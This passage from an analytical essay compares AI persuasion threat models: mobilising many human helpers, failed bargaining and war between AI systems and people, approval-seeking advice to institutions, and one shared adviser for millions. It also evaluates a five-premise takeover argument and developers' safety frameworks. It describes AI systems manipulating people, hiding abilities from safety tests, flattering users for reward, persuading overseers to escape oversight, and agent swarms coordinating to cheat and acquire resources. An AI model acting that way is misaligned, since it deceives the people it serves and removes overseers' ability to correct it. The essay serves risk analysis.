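An AI system could also seek help from large numbers of ordinary people. If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users did something substantial for it, it would have 1,000 helpers. This threat model depends on effect, because people have to make some sacrifice to help, and on reach, because their separate acts have to add up to grave harm.

Secrecy is difficult with many helpers. If each of the 1,000 helpers has a 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. An open movement, such as a campaign against shutting a system down, doesn't need secrecy. People could have good reasons of their own to oppose a shutdown, so such a movement wouldn't prove that the system had manipulated them.

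The helpers might be right about what they gain. Binder compares a persuader to a financial market maker, who profits by arranging trades that leave both sides better off. An AI system that was very good at finding such trades could win people's help by showing them true evidence that helping was in their interest, without any of them knowing what their combined help would achieve.

A system could also change what people expect one another to do. Suppose 100 workers would each join a strike if they expected at least 60 others to join. If they all expect 50, nobody strikes. If they all expect 70, all 100 strike, although nobody's opinion of the strike has changed. Linch counts changing such expectations as persuasion and gives the example of a general who believes that all the other generals support a coup.

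Early evidence would be people in ordinary life making substantial sacrifices because an AI system had asked them to, when nobody had told it to ask. The petition experiments don't qualify, because signing takes very little effort and the researchers chose the goal.

Sceptics can point out that attention is hard to get and that people rarely build mass movements. Even famous politicians mostly rose to power only once or twice, which suggests that time and place mattered as much as talent. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts part of this. It argues that evolution should have made people hard to persuade on important matters in short conversations with parties they don't trust. But friends and partners probably influence people much more, and the personal time this takes limits existing persuasion. AI companions can supply almost unlimited time, so they could have large effects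 without superhuman skill. Relationships take months to form, though, so a movement is slower to build and easier to see coming than a change of mind in one office.

### Threats and bargains that end in conflict

AI systems with aims of their own might bargain openly instead of persuading. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses this possibility with a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. War destroys resources, so both sides would normally prefer some division of them to fighting. The model explains why they might still fail to agree on one.

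Suppose AI systems and people dispute resources worth 100. The AI side has a 40% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI side can then expect 40 − 10 = 30 from war, and people can expect 60 − 10 = 50. Any deal that gives the AI side between 30 and 50 is better for both sides than war.

Disagreement about who would win can eliminate all such deals. If the AI side puts its chance of winning at 60%, it will demand at least 50. If people put theirs at 70%, they will demand at least 60, and there is only 100 to divide. No deal is possible when the two sides' combined overconfidence, here worth 30, exceeds their combined losses from fighting, here 20. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between AI systems and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems' internal workings are hard to interpret, and such a war would be unprecedented.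 The two sides may also analyse the same information very differently.

A good model of people could make this better or worse. A system that predicts people well should make fewer mistakes about what they will accept, but it should also bluff better. People would have no equally good model of the system, and they would underestimate it if it had hidden some of its abilities in safety tests.

Even with perfect information, a deal can fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI side has a 20% chance of winning today and will have a 70% chance next year. People can expect 80 − 10 = 70 if they fight now. If they wait, the AI side will accept no less than the 60 it could expect from a war next year, which leaves people at most 40. A permanent deal that gave the AI side 20 would be better for both than fighting now. But the AI side would gain by breaking it next year, so people have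 no reason to trust it. Goldstein expects large power shifts like this because more data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability, and AI systems may improve themselves.

A war between humans and AI systems could also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes agree, often without discussing it, to spare cities or civilians, because both sides have them and can recognize the limit. Such a shared reference point is called a focal point. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides might find no limit that each expects the other to respect.

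Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. People could measure AI capabilities better, cap how fast they grow, and design AI systems that analyse information as people do. More controversially, they could grant AI systems territory or let them take part in democratic institutions. Better measurement has few drawbacks as a way of preventing war. Granting territory looks much riskier, because the AI side would have more to fight with and might not show restraint in return.

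This threat model relies mainly on prediction and reach. The third condition, effect, works differently here because disaster can come from a threat that fails, whereas in the other threat models people are harmed because a system succeeds in influencing them.

Goldstein argues that AI systems could fight as a side even without a government, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely coordinated systems could still fight like guerrillas. Coordination might begin with strikes or pooled resources. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of OpenAI's agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and that pressured one another and chose leaders. That makes collective action by AI systems less speculative, but coordinating to cheat is far from making demands on humanity. Early evidence for this threat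 model would be agents that jointly withheld something to win a concession.

The model also applies only to systems in a middle range of power. Much weaker systems couldn't threaten anyone, and much stronger ones wouldn't need to bargain. If capabilities rise quickly, systems may not stay in that range for long.

### Approval in place of understanding

A catastrophe might also build up without any human or machine intending it. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. It is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have learned the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than to prevent crime. As systems improve, society may get more of what it measures while people become less able to tell whether this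 is what they wanted.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" in 2025. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to listen to people, and people who lose influence over the economy can then lose it in politics and culture too. Persuasion is one part of this process, and it could make people less likely to resist.

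The harm here comes from training that rewards approval, as with the money assistant, but it occurs through advice to whole institutions. Suppose a ministry replaces its advisory system every year and always picks the one whose reports its managers like best. Managers will soon discover if a report gets next month's budget wrong, so the systems should get better at budgets. But they may not discover an error about pensions for fifteen years, so on that subject the ministry would be choosing systems mostly for how right their reports sound.

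This threat model depends on selection, which requires no plan, and on people failing to correct mistakes. There is some evidence for both. GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI added users' ratings to its reward, and Claude's users rated risky conversations more favorably than other conversations. Nobody has shown that such effects add up to worse decisions across a society. An early sign would be a growing gap between how much decision-makers like their AI advice and how well the resulting decisions turn out years later.

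AI could just as well improve collective judgement. In a 2024 experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, 2,190 people each had three exchanges with an AI system about a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least two months, unlike most of the effects on policy views. Societies have also survived centuries of advertising and partisan newspapers.

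The reply is that this system helped people because it was instructed to argue against the theories. An assistant's reward and instructions determine whether it corrects people or agrees with them, and commercial pressure may favour agreement. That is fair, but the outcome then depends on choices that developers haven't yet made. Christiano's account is also hard to test, because it predicts that things will look fine for a long time, as they would if nothing were wrong.

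### One adviser for millions

The coin-flip study suggests that when millions of people consult the same model, its arbitrary leanings can look like a consensus. This could be dangerous even if the model has no hidden aims and doesn't flatter its users.

A group usually judges better than its members because their mistakes differ. If 101 experts each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow the same AI adviser, which is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. An outsider who sees that the experts are unanimous might still become more confident in their choice.

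People may adopt an AI system's bias without noticing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 1,506 people spent about five minutes writing about social media with an AI system that suggested text. Their views moved 13 percentage points towards the side the suggestions favoured, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. People using such a system aren't setting out to listen to an argument, so they might not think a warning about persuasive chatbots applies to them.

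The danger is probably greatest for questions whose answers we have no agreed way to check, such as which future generations' interests should count or whether AI systems deserve rights. An AI adviser could sincerely try to help and still give a very convincing wrong answer. If governments acted on that answer in ways that were hard to reverse, the mistake could last a very long time.

This case fits the second condition, selection, least well. Training may reward advice for being convincing without selecting for the direction in which it leans. If training doesn't reward convincing advice either, the condition fails, and the system is more like a faulty calculator that everyone uses. It could do just as much harm, so the four conditions don't cover every way a widely used system can be dangerous.

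Competition offers some protection, since people can ask a different company's model. But it works only if the models have different biases, and developers train them on much the same text. An audit could check for shared biases by repeatedly asking each leading model questions that have several defensible answers. Early evidence of a shared influence would be that different models favour the same arbitrary option, and that their users' writing and decisions then become less varied.

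### The five threat models compared

| Threat model | Source | Channel | Leans most on | Early evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive people | A system with its own lasting aim | Trusted advice at work | Selection, effect | Advice that changes when the system's own future is at stake | Leaders already cope with self-interested advisers |
| Many helpers | A system with its own lasting aim | Long relationships, public campaigns | Effect, reach | People taking costly action at a system's unprompted request | Attention is scarce and movements are rare |
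| Failed bargaining | AI systems whose goals conflict with people's | Threats and offers | Prediction, reach | Agents that jointly withhold something to win a concession | AI systems can't act as one side |
| Approval in place of understanding | Training that rewards approval | Advice to institutions | Selection, lack of correction | Popular advice with worsening long-term results | AI can also improve judgement |
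| One adviser | Arbitrary leanings in a widely used model | Ordinary advice and writing help | Reach | Less variety in users' decisions | Competing models offer other views |

### Forethought's argument, premise by premise

Linch's December 2026 article for Forethought combines several of these threats into one argument with five premises:

1. AI persuasion is already well within the human range.
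2. It can go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Many of the ways in which AI is likeliest to take over, especially early on, would rely on superhuman manipulation.
4. Persuasion at or above the best human level could be catastrophic in other ways too.
5. People should do much more to reduce and counteract its effects.

"Superhuman" here means clearly better than the best humans in several important respects. Linch's examples include being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. The term doesn't require irresistible arguments or anything like hypnosis, and Linch excludes crude force, such as a robot pointing a gun.

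The first premise is well supported. Linch now rates AI systems from mid-2026 between professional and peak human level at persuasion in experiments, but still below professional level in ordinary life. One reason for the lower rating is that occupations built on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for office work. Adoption has been much faster in software, where AI can do many tasks at a professional level.

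The second premise is less certain. Binder supports it by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system could out-persuade any human with true evidence alone. Yet growth in model size will not get there quickly. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that ten times as much training computation raises persuasiveness by about 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, a system that now moves people by 13 points would need about 600 times as much computation to move them by 18:

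10^(5/1.8) ≈ 600

Training a model specifically to persuade works faster, but the model may have less room to improve at persuasion than at mathematics because of how humans evolved. The abilities to persuade and to resist persuasion have presumably affected people's survival and reproduction for a very long time.

The third premise depends on the order in which AI systems gain their abilities. Tadepalli explains that persuasion might matter early because an AI system could convince people to act for it before it can act in the world by itself. One reply is that influence adds little once a system can get what it wants by other means. Suppose a system would succeed 10% of the time without persuasion, and persuasion would turn half of its failures into successes. Persuasion then adds 45 percentage points to its chance of success, but it adds only 5 if the system would succeed 90% of the time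 anyway.

Hacking ability has advanced faster than many expected. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Outside experiments, no AI system has shown a comparable ability to influence people.

Linch wrote most of the article before a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that developers will build or deploy superhuman persuasion before they fully automate that research, and leans towards pausing AI development as a higher priority. This shortens the period in which persuasion would be the easiest route to power, but doesn't refute the third premise.

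The reply also has limits. Breaking into a computer doesn't give a system the legal authority to build a data centre, and people who notice the break-in can disconnect the machine. A system that could hack but not fight would still gain from keeping people calm, divided or grateful. Persuasion probably remains useful as long as a system depends on people for electricity, hardware or permission, and ending that dependence would take much more than skill at hacking.

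The fourth premise doesn't depend on takeover. Linch's examples are people coming to believe false things that make them worse at handling the arrival of superhuman AI, or settling permanently on preferences they would have rejected after better reflection. Winning people's approval instead of improving their understanding could cause the first, and having a single adviser for millions of people could cause either. These harms would take time to build up, so a very rapid advance in AI might happen first. But they require only peak human ability, and a widely used adviser could cause them through its arbitrary leanings with even less.

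The fifth premise holds if useful measures exist. Bengio and colleagues find mixed evidence for all the measures proposed so far. People who know a lot about AI are deceived just as often as others, and training models to be truthful can inadvertently reward subtler deception. These findings support more research better than they support any particular remedy. Independent advisers and limits on what one person can approve are still worthwhile, because they also protect against human persuaders.

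### How institutions treat the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers manipulation mainly as a form of misuse, but it also mentions that persuasive systems could evade oversight. In February 2026 it concluded that AI systems were often at least as persuasive as non-experts, but in June Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had outperformed experts in conversation. The report's other main finding, that evidence from ordinary life is limited, still holds.

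In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe harm. Google would then have to assess the remaining risk and make a documented safety case before releasing the model to the public. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model because it expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

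The threshold is in the framework's section on misuse, which covers people who use a model to cause harm. Many of the safeguards listed there, such as verifying users and moderating accounts, would do nothing about an assistant that had learned during training to flatter. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how often models try to manipulate people and how well they succeed, which is relevant to both kinds of influence. Google's separate rules on misalignment cover whether a model could get around basic oversight. Persuading an overseer might qualify, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion.

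OpenAI has changed its position on persuasion more than once. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, on a scale from low to critical. The April 2025 version tracks three categories and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

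In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or to its ordinary usage rules. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is more critical, pointing out that persuasion didn't even become a research category, OpenAI's label for risks it is still studying, and that covering persuasion had been a strength of the original framework. The criticism seems justified, because restrictions on campaigning apply to customers, and the GPT-4o update, released ten days after the new framework, went wrong without a malicious customer.

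Manipulation has since returned in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code matters to developers before they release a model, whereas Article 5 of the Act prohibits particular practices.

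The document defines three tiers of severity for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for an influence campaign, which leaves accounts and posts as evidence. It is less convincing for an adviser with a hidden leaning, since most people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment found such an adviser helpful. One of the framework's examples of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but a slow decline in people's judgement could do far more harm without any such incident.

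These rules may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to a critical level of hacking ability. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, which has no category for persuasion.
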